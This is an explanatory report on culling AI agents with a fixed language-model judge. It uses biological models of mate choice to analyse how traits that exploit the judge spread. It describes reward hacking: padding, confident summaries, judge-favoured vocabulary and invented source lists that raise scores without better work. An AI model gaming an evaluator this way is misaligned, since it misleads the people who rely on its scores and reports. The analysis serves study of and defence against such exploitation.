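# Selection by a fixed AI judge and the evolution of traits that exploit it

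## What it means to cull AI agents with a model judge

Culling AI agents means deleting the ones that score lowest and refilling the population with altered copies of the rest. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps under written instructions, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The scores often come from a second language model, the judge, which is instructed to grade the agents' work. The survivors may be better at the task, or they may be no better and have survived because they produce the kind of work that the judge overrates. Evidence on which of these happens, under what conditions and how fast, ranges from studies of animal courtship to experiments that train one chatbot on another's judgments.

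Suppose a company wants an agent that writes market reports. It sets up twenty agents on the same underlying model, each with slightly different instructions, and has them all report on the same subject. A judge marks every report out of ten. The company deletes the ten agents with the lowest marks, copies the ten survivors to restore the number to twenty, and has a program rewrite a line or two of each copy's instructions. It repeats this process perhaps thirty times. The company wants accurate and useful reports (the intended quality), but the process selects agents only by their marks.

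Working systems look much like this. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built one in which the higher-scoring half of each generation become parents and rewritten offspring fill the empty places. Their populations held four candidates and ran for three rounds. (A candidate is whatever the loop keeps or discards. Theirs were pieces of work such as programs and charts, but an agent, a prompt or a saved version of a model can fill the same role.)

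Culling agents with a model judge meets the conditions for natural selection. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes the precise form of the third principle, which is that parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to future generations. None of the principles refers to genes. The twenty agents differ in their instructions, the marks determine which of them leave copies, and each copy keeps nearly all of its parent's text.

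Suppose this judge gives an extra mark to any report that ends with a confident summary, whatever the rest contains. Suppose also that a chance rewrite has given two of the twenty agents an instruction to write one. If the extra mark always keeps such agents in the top ten, and the instruction is always copied intact, the number of agents with it rises to four after the first round, eight after the second, sixteen after the third and twenty after the fourth. No agent knows anything about the judge or is trying to please it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system on the scorer's mistakes, even if no part of the system understands them.

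An instruction to check every figure against its source would spread by the same arithmetic if the judge gave enough credit for accuracy. The loop doesn't distinguish between the two lines, but only the summary line is a judge-exploiting trait, a heritable feature that raises a candidate's score by more than it raises the intended quality.

Many real loops use more feedback than the one with the reports. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the model that does the rewriting receives the judge's written criticisms and can aim its changes at whatever lost marks. This probably speeds up the evolution of good and bad traits alike, but exploitation doesn't depend on it.

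### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (for "large language model"), and its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Rules for grading a blog post are very hard to program, measures of word overlap with a reference answer work badly, and human graders are slow and expensive. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

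There are three standard ways to set up the grading, all described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The judge can score a single output, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It can compare two outputs and name the better one. Or it can grade an output against a supplied reference answer. Comparison picks up finer differences than separate scores do, but it can take many more judgments, since twenty agents make 190 pairs.

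A reference answer matters most where the judge might otherwise accept a mistake. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings. With a reference solution, it did so in 3. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but graded it wrongly because the answers it was shown misled it. A bad output that the judge accepts as good is a false pass, and the effects described in the rest of this report depend on false passes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that references discourage a judge from favouring length and irrelevant detail. However, a task with a reference answer for every case often has less need of a judge.

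The 80 percent figure is also less reassuring in a culling loop, because it describes ordinary answers, which the loop stops producing over time. Wahi notes that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured agreement with human labels and still come to dominate the output of a system optimized against that judge.

By 2026 model judges were used for much more than comparing chatbots. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists scoring and ranking models, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), and filtering machine-written training data. It also describes judges that run their own checks before giving a verdict. Older judges see only the material they are given, so one that judges market reports could not find out whether a report's sources exist.

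People mostly prefer an automatic test where one is available. The best-known systems that evolve programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, rely on a computable measure of success. Zhao and colleagues used a judge because so many tasks have no such measure. *Agent-GWO* (2026), a method for evolving the prompts of a group of agents, uses both. On problems with known answers, accuracy decides which agents lead, and the judge only breaks ties. On other problems, the judge's scores alone determine an agent's fitness, so the judge has the most power where it is hardest to check whether it is right.

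### Where selection leaves its mark

Wahi distinguishes three places where optimization against a score can act: a model's weights, the choice among sampled outputs, and persistent text.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning against a judge, the model produces many answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The change lasts, and it is hard to tell from the weights what the model has learned.

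The second place is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs for the same request and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change between requests. A single call can still exploit the judge, because drawing more outputs raises the chance that one of them hits a rare blind spot.

Persistent text covers prompts, stored memories and skills (files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job). Anyone can read this text, compare versions and restore an old one. But one bad line in a shared prompt affects every later task that uses that prompt, and a short edit can change behaviour a great deal. Wahi acknowledges that the division leaves some things out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also counts tools, workflows and the ways agents communicate among the parts that such methods now alter.

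Lewontin's three principles, which require variation, selection and inheritance, can be used to test how far the biology carries over. A pool of prompts or agents meets all three if each new generation is derived from the better half of the last. Best-of-n has variation and selection but no inheritance, so nothing accumulates from one request to the next, and it can only return what the model could already produce.

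Training a model's weights fits the idea of selection less neatly. The sampled answers vary and their scores affect the training, but the answers do not reproduce. Instead, an algorithm slightly adjusts one set of weights, which makes certain kinds of answer more common. This resembles a change of frequencies in a population but isn't one. If developers train several versions of a model side by side, drop the worst and continue from copies of the best, the versions do form a population.

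Some systems mix these arrangements. Many prompt optimizers keep only the current best version and replace it when a rewrite scores higher, so the line of descent narrows to a single individual every round. Best-of-n regains inheritance if its winners later serve as training data. A result about one arrangement, especially about speed, therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Fixed judges, luck and bias

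A fixed judge keeps the same weights and instructions while the candidates change, so any weakness it has in the first round remains in later rounds. *Agent-GWO*, for example, keeps the judge's model, prompt and sampling settings identical throughout.

The alternative to a fixed judge is co-adaptation, in which judge and candidates change in response to each other. A team that notices its agents have learned to pad their reports, for example, might rewrite the judge's instructions to penalise padding. This may not be safer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of cases where AI systems earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Even a fixed judge can give the same report different marks, since language models usually pick their words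 partly at random.

That randomness is one kind of error, and its effects under selection differ from those of bias. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck alone can raise the scores in a selection loop. They ran two methods that evolve the text given to agents, eight times each, on a set of command-line tasks. Inside the loop, scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. They then retested every intermediate version, running it eight times on each task instead of once. The real change was between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2. The loop had kept versions that scored well by luck and recorded their scores as progress. The scores came from automatic pass-or-fail tests, so there was no judge to exploit.

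When Zeng and colleagues had model judges pick the better of two skills from records of agents using them, the judges were right 45 to 49 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Selection may therefore favour neither quality nor exploitation, leaving the population to drift at random, which is a third possibility beyond the two in the original question.

*Agent-GWO* averages its judge's scores over three runs to reduce random error, but averaging does not reduce an error that points the same way every time. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an account of prompt-optimization loops in commercial use, notes that such an error can be harmless. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same and selection is unaffected. The error does harm when it varies with some feature of the candidates, like the extra mark for a confident summary. Wahi describes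 judges' generosity towards superficially tidy work as a consistent direction of error that an optimizer can follow. A bias of this kind should push separate runs towards the same trait, whereas random error pushes them apart.

### What would count as an answer

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. The law is too general to settle anything about a particular selection loop, because it doesn't specify when the measure fails or by how much.

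To show that selection has favoured exploitation, a study first needs an independent measure of intended quality, one that the selection process never uses. Hidden correct answers are the cleanest kind. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against a frozen judge that had no access to the answers, and used the answers only to measure accuracy. If the judge's score rises while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the higher score does not reflect better work. A flat measure could also mean that the candidates had little left to learn from that training, so it helps to run the same training with correct answers as the reward, as Wang did.

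A second model judge is a poor substitute for hidden answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that training against three judges at once raised the rate at which wrong answers also fooled a fourth judge, not used in the training, from 0.56 to 0.85. True accuracy did not change. New test questions alone don't solve the problem either. They can expose a candidate that has memorised the old questions, but if the same judge marks them, a trick that fools the judge will still work.

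Selection by a fixed judge does not always lead to exploitation and can improve true performance. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, evolved agent programs for simulated online shopping under a frozen judge and withheld the true rewards until a later audit. Mean true reward had risen from 0.315 to 0.780, and the selected programs did just as well on shopping tasks not used in the search. The researchers had first tuned the judge on other shopping tasks with known rewards, which most users of judges can't do. But an untuned judge with a fixed scoring guide also produced a large gain, from 0.306 to 0.697.

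A gap between score and check isn't enough to show exploitation, because luck also produces gaps. The command-line runs had a gap of more than six points, but nobody identified an exploit. The second requirement is therefore a trait that explains the gap. In one of the commercial loops, the judge accepted 23.1 percent of an agent's explanations before the optimizer wrapped them in vocabulary the judge favoured, and 80.0 percent afterward. Wahi found no change in how precisely the agent identified defects. The trait in this case is the added vocabulary, which is visible in the prompt.

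Zeng and colleagues searched for such a trait in 27 combinations of model and benchmark on which evolved text had gained more than 3 points. For each, they picked the one instruction in the text that seemed most responsible and gave that sentence alone to the original agent. This recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. The sentence typically suited a quirk of the grading, such as giving credit for only one answer format. When the researchers fixed the gradings that had such quirks and rescored the same evolved text, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

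## Four biological models of how a chooser shapes what it chooses

The sentences that Zeng and colleagues isolated raised scores because they suited quirks in the grading. Biologists have long studied a similar effect in courtship. In many species, females choose males by their songs, colours or dances, and sons inherit the traits that attracted their mothers. The female corresponds roughly to the judge and the males to the candidates. The best-known result is the peacock's tail, which is large and conspicuous but does nothing obvious to keep the bird alive.

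*Processing Bias* (Renoult and Mendelson, 2019) sorts the usual explanations for mating displays into three groups. A display may fit a bias that females' senses and brains already had. Offspring may inherit both the display and the preference for it, so that each strengthens the other. Or the display may be a reliable sign of a male's health. In a fourth model, chase-away selection, females evolve resistance to displays that harm them. More than one explanation can hold for the same animal, but each makes a different assumption about the chooser, so they don't all apply to a judge that never changes.

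### Sensory exploitation

In sensory exploitation, the female's response exists before the male trait that exploits it. Suppose female frogs' ears are most sensitive to a certain pitch, for reasons unrelated to mating. A male whose call happens to be closer to that pitch attracts more mates. His sons inherit the call, and it spreads. This can happen even if the females don't change and the call carries no information about the male.

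The biologists Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand proposed this model, and John Endler extended it by asking where the bias comes from. *An Evaluation of the Role of Sensory Drive*, a study of African lake fish, describes Endler's version as a chain in which the environment determines which signals travel well, the senses evolve to be most sensitive to those signals, and courtship displays then evolve to match the senses. In water that lets through mostly red light, for instance, eyes should become sensitive to red and males should turn red. Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, point out that this reasoning yields testable predictions about the direction in which signals will evolve.

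The same should hold for a model judge. Its biases come from its own training, which ended before the first candidate appeared. Someone who measured those biases in advance could predict which traits would spread in a culling loop, then run the loop to test the prediction.

A sensory trap is a more specific kind of exploitation, in which the signaller imitates one particular thing that already triggers a fixed response in the receiver. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* gives the example of a cricket whose mating call closely resembles the calls of the bats that hunt it. A female that hears the call startles, which is a good response to a bat. This shakes the leaf she is on, and the male finds her by the vibration.

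General biases are easier to exploit than specific responses. *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* argues that more species can exploit a bias than can use mimicry, because the deceiver doesn't have to resemble anything specific. In an AI judge, a general bias might be extra marks for length. A trap, which exploits a specific response, would be a list of invented sources formatted like a real one, since a judge has good reason to reward real sources. The trap is harder to remove, because a judge that stopped rewarding source lists would also stop rewarding honest ones.

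A deceptive sensory trap can become a reliable signal, as Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*. Knowing how a trait first gained its advantage therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is informative later.

Renoult and Mendelson propose that the pleasure of easy processing is a general source of biases. Brains use a great deal of energy, and evolution has tuned them to process the sights and sounds of their habitat accurately and efficiently. On this account, pleasure partly serves to monitor how well the processing is going. But people are usually unaware of where the pleasure comes from and attribute it to what they are looking at. They come to prefer whatever their brains process easily, whether or not it is good for them, and other animals probably do the same.

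Some of the evidence for this proposal concerns written text. People are more willing to trust and follow instructions in high-contrast type. Reading an email three times instead of once raises their estimate of how many others would agree with it. Renoult also measured how efficiently a simple model of the visual system encoded photographs of women's faces. This efficiency explained up to 17 percent of the variation in how attractive men found the faces. The review notes another possible explanation, which is that smooth skin is easy to encode and may also indicate health.

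If females prefer a display because it is easy to process, the display should evolve to resemble the patterns of the habitat and then stop changing, whereas females should prefer the most extreme form of a display that indicates quality. For a language model acting as judge, the training text corresponds to the habitat, so winning candidates should drift towards familiar, predictable prose. This would happen even if the judge felt no pleasure, as long as its scores rose with fluency.

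Learning can also produce a preference for extremes. A rat that has learned to pick a slightly elongated rectangle over a square will pick an even longer rectangle over the one it was trained on. Psychologists call this peak shift, and it matters for judges that learn from earlier winners.

### Runaway selection

Sensory exploitation takes the female's preference as given. Ronald Fisher, a founder of mathematical genetics, argued in 1915 and 1930 that the preference evolves too. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit Fisher with filling a major gap in Darwin's theory, which had no genetic account of why females evolve preferences when males contribute only sperm.

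Fisher's argument begins with an ornament that some females prefer, perhaps because the healthiest males have it. A female with a strong preference mates with a highly ornamented male. Her sons tend to inherit the ornament, and her daughters tend to inherit the preference. As more females prefer the ornament, males who have it get more mates. Genes for the ornament therefore spread, and so do genes for the preference, because the same families carry both. Fisher expected the ornament and the preference to develop at increasing speed, long after the ornament had stopped indicating health, until the ornament's danger to males outweighed the extra matings.

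This remained a verbal argument until Russell Lande turned it into equations in 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, set out the basic model. Let z be the average length of males' tails and y the tail length that the average female most prefers. In each generation they change by

Δz = ½ G β

Δy = ½ B β

Here β is the overall force of selection on tail length, positive if longer-tailed males leave more offspring. G is the genetic variance of tail length, a measure of how much males differ in it for heritable reasons. B is the genetic covariance of tail length and preference, positive if families with genes for long tails also tend to have genes for preferring them. The factors of ½ appear because only males have the ornament, so selection acts on one of each offspring's two parents.

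The second equation contains no direct selection on the preference. Lande assumed that every female mates and that being choosy does not reduce her survival or fertility. Preference changes only because its genes tend to be inherited with the genes for tails. Mate choice links the two sets of genes by bringing them together in the same offspring, even when they lie on different chromosomes.

What happens next depends on β. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, write it out for females who each have a favourite length and lose interest as males depart from it in either direction. Slightly rearranged, their formula is

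β = (θ − z)/ω² + (y − z)/ν²

The tail length that is best for survival is θ. The first term pulls tails towards θ, weakly if ω² is large. The second pulls them towards the females' favourite, weakly if ν² is large. The two forces cancel when

z = (y + αθ)/(1 + α), where α = ν²/ω²

If θ = 0, ω² = 50 and ν² = 10, then α is 0.2. If females prefer a tail length of 10, the equilibrium length is 10/1.2, or about 8.3. This is slightly shorter than females prefer because long tails are dangerous.

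But the balance point moves if the preference does. Dividing one of Lande's equations by the other shows that y rises by B/G for each unit that z rises. If B/G is 0.6, then each extra unit of tail raises the preference by 0.6 and the balance point by 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The tails gain on their target and eventually reach it. If B/G is 1.5, each unit of tail moves the balance point by 1.25. The target now recedes faster than the tails approach it, the gap widens, and selection grows stronger with every generation. This is runaway selection, and it requires

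B/G > 1 + α

Lande's condition for runaway is hard to meet. Mead and Arnold report that runaway is possible in every type of model that biologists have built on Lande's, but they suspect that stable outcomes are more common in nature. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* tested the condition in simulated populations, checking every generation from the 100th to the 10,000th. Under one of its models of preference, no run met the condition in any of those generations.

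### Why a fixed judge rules out runaway

A fixed judge has a constant y. The covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so B = 0, and Lande's second equation correctly gives no change in the preference. The condition for runaway becomes 0 > 1 + α, which is never true. Strict runaway therefore can't occur under a fixed judge, however strong its biases are.

What remains is Lande's first equation with a stationary target. With the numbers above and G = 0.5, the gap between the tails and their balance point shrinks by 3 percent per generation, so half of it disappears in about 23 generations. Progress is fastest at the start and then slows down, whereas in runaway it speeds up. (A culling loop would move faster than this, other things being equal. Every candidate faces the judge, so the halves in Lande's equations drop out.)

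Under these equations, an AI judge may also get more of what it favours than a peahen does. In nature, predators and hunger keep tails shorter than females prefer. No such force exists in a loop that keeps or deletes agents purely on their marks. This is equivalent to making ω² infinite, so α is zero and the balance point is y, the judge's favourite value. Agents should then evolve all the way to y, unless something like a length limit or a penalty for computing time stops them.

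Many judges may give more credit for more of some feature, without favouring a particular value. The second term of β is then constant, and the trait grows at a steady rate for as long as the judge keeps responding and the candidates keep varying. This can produce extreme exaggeration without runaway. Growth stops when the judge's response levels off, when the trait's disadvantages offset the credit it earns, or when rewriting produces nothing more extreme. The response of a judge that marks out of ten must level off because scores have a maximum, but a judge that compares pairs of reports has no such ceiling and could keep preferring the longer one indefinitely.

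All this is what biologists call sensory exploitation, because the chooser's bias came first and the chooser doesn't change. The confident summary that spread to all twenty agents in four rounds is a simple example.

Separate runs would differ more if the judge could change. In Lande's model, every possible preference has its own balance point, and a stable population can drift from one to another by chance. Uyeda and colleagues simulated thousands of pairs of initially identical populations and found that chance could make the ornaments and preferences of a pair so different that the two populations would seldom interbreed, in some cases within a thousand generations. A fixed judge's preferences can't drift, but separate runs may still end with different traits if the judge has several biases and the runs happen to find different ones first.

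Runaway becomes possible again if the judge's preferences move with the candidates' traits. The most obvious way to cause this is to retrain the judge on the winners. The next judge then also rewards whatever the winners have in common, including any exploits. This doesn't guarantee runaway, because with α at zero the preference still has to move further than the trait does. A judge that learned to favour the average winner would soon settle on the candidates as they are. A judge trained to tell winners from losers is more worrying, because peak shift could lead it to favour something more extreme than any winner so far.

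The closest match to Fisher's process would be a population of models that both produce work and judge it. Suppose the models whose reports win also serve as the next round's judges, and models inclined to pad their reports also rate padded reports highly. Padding and the preference for padding would then spread together, and B would literally be positive. Copying each winning agent along with the instructions of the judge that picked it would have a similar effect, and rewriting a scoring guide after reading the winning reports would have a weaker one.

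If the judge stays fixed, B is still zero even when the agents and the judge are built on the same language model. The judge may favour the agents' style from the start, but this is one more bias for the agents to exploit.

### Honest signals

Neither of these models requires the display to give the female accurate information about the male. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that displays are usually accurate, and argued in 1975 that females prefer extravagant displays because the displays are a burden. A weak male with an enormous tail would soon die, so a male that survives with one must be strong. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all signals, arguing that their wastefulness makes them reliable.

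Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, recount that early mathematical models failed to support Zahavi's idea. One difficulty was that a female who picks a handicapped male passes the handicap on to her sons. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should produce males with only one leg and one eye.

In 1977, Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size might burden a strong male less than a weak one. The economist Michael Spence had already made nearly the same argument about job applicants. In his model, education doesn't make anyone a better worker, but employers can still use it to identify able applicants because able people complete it with less time, money and effort.

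Alan Grafen expressed the 1977 idea as a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, each male chooses how much to advertise given his quality, and females see only the advertisement. In the stable outcome, higher-quality males advertise more, and females judge males' quality correctly. Grafen concluded that honesty requires waste and that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists agreed.

Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's model but reject this conclusion. The equations restrict marginal cost (the cost of advertising a little more) and how it differs between good and poor males, but they don't determine an honest male's total cost. Grafen obtained a positive total by separately assuming that the worst males incur no cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, later derived the general solution and found stable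 honest signals that cost the sender something, signals that cost nothing, and signals that benefit the sender whatever the receiver does. A signal stays honest because cheating would be costly, and honest signallers never incur that cost.

To illustrate the condition with numbers, suppose that the judge of the market reports adds 3 marks if a report gives a source for every figure, and that agents have a fixed budget of words and web searches, so they lose marks elsewhere when they spend effort on sources. A careful agent that noted its sources as it worked loses 1 mark by listing them, while a careless agent loses 4 because it has to go back and search for them.

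The careful agent gains 3 − 1 = 2 marks by listing its sources. The careless agent would end up 1 mark worse off. Agents that list sources therefore survive only if they are careful, and the judge is right to reward the lists. If b is the bonus, the signal is honest when

cost to a good candidate < b < cost to a poor candidate

The signal would be just as honest if the careful agent could list its sources without losing any marks, so its honesty doesn't depend on waste. If both types lost the same number of marks, no size of loss would separate them. At a loss of 2 marks each, both would gain overall by listing sources, and at 4 marks each, neither would.

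Now suppose that the careless agent can invent its sources at a loss of half a mark, and that the judge cannot look them up. The careless agent gains 2.5 marks, more than the careful one, and selection begins to favour forgery. The reports look the same as before, and the source list has become a judge-exploiting trait only because it is now easy to fake. Language models can produce the outward signs of good work very easily, so many features that a judge might reward are probably judge-exploiting traits too.

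Checking can make faking expensive again. Suppose that an agent caught with an invented source forfeits the bonus and loses 6 more marks. If the chance of being caught is p, inventing sources brings an average gain of

3(1 − p) − 6p − 0.5 = 2.5 − 9p

This is negative once p is above about 0.28. If each agent's marks are an average over many reports, catching a little over a quarter of forgeries would be enough to make forging a losing strategy. Careful agents would lose nothing except through false alarms. With only one report per agent in each round, most forgers would escape detection and survive that round, but their descendants would probably be caught later.

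Magnus Enquist's model of animal contests, which Penn and Számadó describe, has the same logic. Each animal can give either of two calls before a fight, and neither call itself reduces its fitness. A weak animal that gives the call of a strong one scares off other weak animals, but it sometimes has to fight a strong one. The calls stay honest if weak animals lose more from those fights than they gain by bluffing.

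A signal can also take honest senders little effort because it is a by-product of what they do anyway. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* simulated microbes in which cooperators emitted a baseline signal without losing fitness, while liars lost fitness by making it. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then they were extremely rare. The records a program leaves when an agent actually runs a test resemble the cooperators' baseline signal, provided the agent can't write such records itself.

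Signals can also be partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game that allowed both fully honest, costly signalling and partly honest signalling, and the partly honest kind evolved far more often.

In honest-signalling models, choosers benefit from accurate information and respond in whatever way serves them best, so they would stop responding to a signal that became worthless. A fixed judge would keep awarding 3 marks for source lists even after every agent had learned to forge them. Whether signals stay honest under a fixed judge therefore depends entirely on how much candidates lose by faking them.

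### Chase-away selection

Brett Holland and William Rice proposed a model in 1998 in which exploitation provokes resistance. It begins like sensory exploitation, with a male display that fits a bias females already have. The females who respond most strongly mate too often or with the wrong males, so they leave fewer offspring. Selection then favours females who respond less strongly. Males need a stronger display to get the same response, so displays grow while their effect on females weakens. In Fisher's process, by contrast, the females' preference grows along with the ornament.

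Mead and Arnold review later models of this conflict. One assumes that a female's fertility rises with her first few mates and falls with further ones. Depending on the details, displays and resistance may reach a balance, go through repeated cycles, or keep changing together at a constant rate.

A fixed judge does not evolve resistance. Rice found in 1996 that males adapt at females' expense when an experimenter stops the females from evolving. However, candidates that already receive the full bonus gain nothing from a more extreme version of the trait. Exploits under a fixed judge should therefore be long-lasting, but they may be less extreme than those that evolve against a judge that can evolve resistance.

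### How far the models apply to AI judges

The table compares a fixed judge, a judge that its developers retrain as the candidates change, and a fixed judge whose verdicts depend partly on verification, such as looking up sources or running code.

| Model | Assumption about the chooser | Fixed judge | Retrained judge | Judge backed by verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory exploitation | Its biases are older than the trait | Applies in full | Applies until retraining removes the bias | Applies to whatever the checks miss |
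| Runaway selection | Its preference changes with the trait | Impossible, since B = 0 | Possible if the preference moves further than the trait | Impossible while the judge stays fixed |
| Honest signalling | It responds only to signals that are worth heeding | Holds only where faking happens to cost more than it gains | Holds if retraining withdraws credit from signals that have become easy to fake | Holds where the risk of being caught outweighs the gain |
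| Chase-away selection | Choosing badly harms it, so it evolves resistance | Impossible, since no resistance develops | Possible if retraining uses exposed exploits, unlikely if it uses past winners | Checks resist from the start but do not adapt |

An important difference between the judge and an animal choosing a mate is that the judge has no offspring and loses nothing by choosing badly. A female who picks a poor mate may leave fewer descendants, so her species' preferences are themselves under selection. According to *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a CSHL Press supplement to a biology textbook, even slight direct selection on the preference in Lande's model carries the population to whichever preference is best for the females' own immediate fitness. Mead and Arnold add that when a preference lowers fitness, selection sometimes eliminates both the preference and the ornament, although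 newer models allow for other outcomes.

Critics attacked Lande's assumption that choosing doesn't affect the chooser's survival or reproduction as a simplification, but it is literally true of an AI judge. When the judge passes a bad market report, the company that relies on the report bears the loss, and the judge stays the same. The company can take over the role of natural selection by replacing a judge that makes costly mistakes, but it first has to find those mistakes, and it can't do so from the judge's own scores.

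## Experiments on animals, simulated receivers and fixed image classifiers

Of the four models, only sensory exploitation fully applies to a fixed judge. To test it in animals, biologists try to show that the chooser's bias is older than the trait that exploits it. They can't experiment on extinct ancestors, so they look for the bias in living relatives that never evolved the trait. Artificial receivers allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can keep one fixed and observe which traits evolve.

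### Túngara frogs

The túngara frog is small and common in Panama, and its males call at night to attract females. Every call contains a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in 0.4 seconds. A male can add up to six short, harsh sounds called chucks, and usually does so when many rivals are nearby. Experimenters test females in a dark chamber with a loudspeaker at each end, and count a choice when the female comes within 10 centimetres of either speaker. In one set of tests, 3,135 of 3,662 females chose a whine with a chuck over a whine alone.

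A frog's ear has one organ for low frequencies, which responds to the whine, and another for high frequencies, which responds to the chuck. Ryan, Fox and Wilczynski (1990), in *Sexual selection for sensory exploitation in the frog Physalaemus pustulosus*, found that the high-frequency organ responds best to a pitch slightly below that of the average chuck. Chucks deeper than average should therefore stimulate the ear more, and females do prefer them. The researchers found the same tuning in a related frog from Ecuador, *P. coloradorum*, whose males never chuck. They concluded that the tuning was older than the chuck and rejected runaway selection, in which the preference and the chuck would have evolved together.

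In *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, an interview with Sridhar (2017), Ryan described later experiments that added artificial sounds to the whine in place of chucks. Many of these sounds would have made males much more attractive, although no male produces them. The females evidently had biases that no male had yet exploited.

In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) disputed this history. Ryan and Rand had reported in 1993 that female *coloradorum* preferred their own males' calls with three túngara chucks added, which suggested that the preference was also older than the chuck. Ron repeated the test with a single chuck, tested two more species whose males don't produce chucks, and combined the results with published ones.

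| Females tested | Do their males chuck? | Chose whine alone | Chose whine with chuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog | Yes | 527 | 3,135 |
| *petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 2 | 13 |
| *petersi*, Puyo | No | 7 | 15 |
| *petersi*, La Selva | No | 7 | 11 |
| *coloradorum* | No | 9 | 11 |
| Unnamed species D | No | 13 | 6 |
| *randi* | No | 14 | 5 |
| *enesefae* | No | 15 | 12 |

Only the two groups whose males chuck showed a statistically clear preference for chucks, and female *randi* clearly preferred calls without them. Ron placed these results on a family tree built from DNA and inferred that the common ancestor of the túngara frog and its closest relatives had no preference for chucks. The sound and the preference seemed to have evolved together, as they would in Fisher's process. Ron suspected that loudness explained the 1993 result, because adding three chucks nearly doubles the energy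 of a *coloradorum* call and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls.

Ron's evidence has gaps too. Half of the species in the group were untested, and when Ron filled in their preferences at random, the ancestor's preference became uncertain in all 20 attempts. Some samples were also small: 15 of 22 females from Puyo chose the chuck, but Ron counted this as no preference because chance could explain it. Ron accepts that the preference may still have come before the chuck within the younger branch that contains the túngara frog and *petersi*.

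The disagreement is more about the females' preferences than about their ears. In Ron's figures, the high-frequency organ is most sensitive to pitches between about 2,130 and 2,550 hertz in all six species measured, whether or not they produce chucks, so the tuning is probably old. But female *randi* avoid a sound that stimulates their ears more. A sensitive ear doesn't guarantee a preference, because the brain also affects the choice. Likewise, a feature of a report may strongly affect an AI judge's internal workings without raising the report's mark, and only a comparison of marks with and without the feature can show whether it does.

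Ryan told Sridhar in 2016 that the 1990 finding still held, and mentioned a review he wrote with Molly Cummings that covered a couple of hundred supporting studies. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds because it doesn't show how often the prediction failed.

Later work found that females compare numbers of chucks by their ratio (UT News, *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males*, 2011). Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, but going from five to six raises it by only 20%, so each extra chuck helps a male less than the one before. If an AI judge responded to the number of sources or headings in the same way, exaggeration would slow even though the judge always preferred more.

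### Swordtails and guppies

Male swordtails, which are small freshwater fish, have a long coloured extension, called a sword, on the lower edge of the tail. Males of a related species, the southern platyfish, have no sword. Alexandra Basolo attached plastic swords to male platyfish, coloured for some and transparent for others, so that every male was handled the same way and carried the same weight. Basolo reported in 1990 that female platyfish preferred the males with coloured swords.

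The experiment shows that the preference exists, but not how old it is. In 1994, Axel Meyer and colleagues published a DNA-based family tree in which swords had appeared and disappeared several times. The platyfish's ancestors might therefore have had swords, and the preference could be left over from them. Basolo responded in 1995 by testing a more distant relative, from a genus without swords, and its females preferred swords too. Ron counts the swordtails among only three other cases in which a family tree shows that the bias is older than the trait.

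Female swordtails may prefer males that look large, rather than the sword itself. In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed females altered video images and found that the sword works largely by making the male look bigger. The females would then have a general bias for size, which a larger body would satisfy equally well. An AI judge that seems to reward long lists of sources might similarly be rewarding length. It is worth finding out which, because general biases are easier to exploit.

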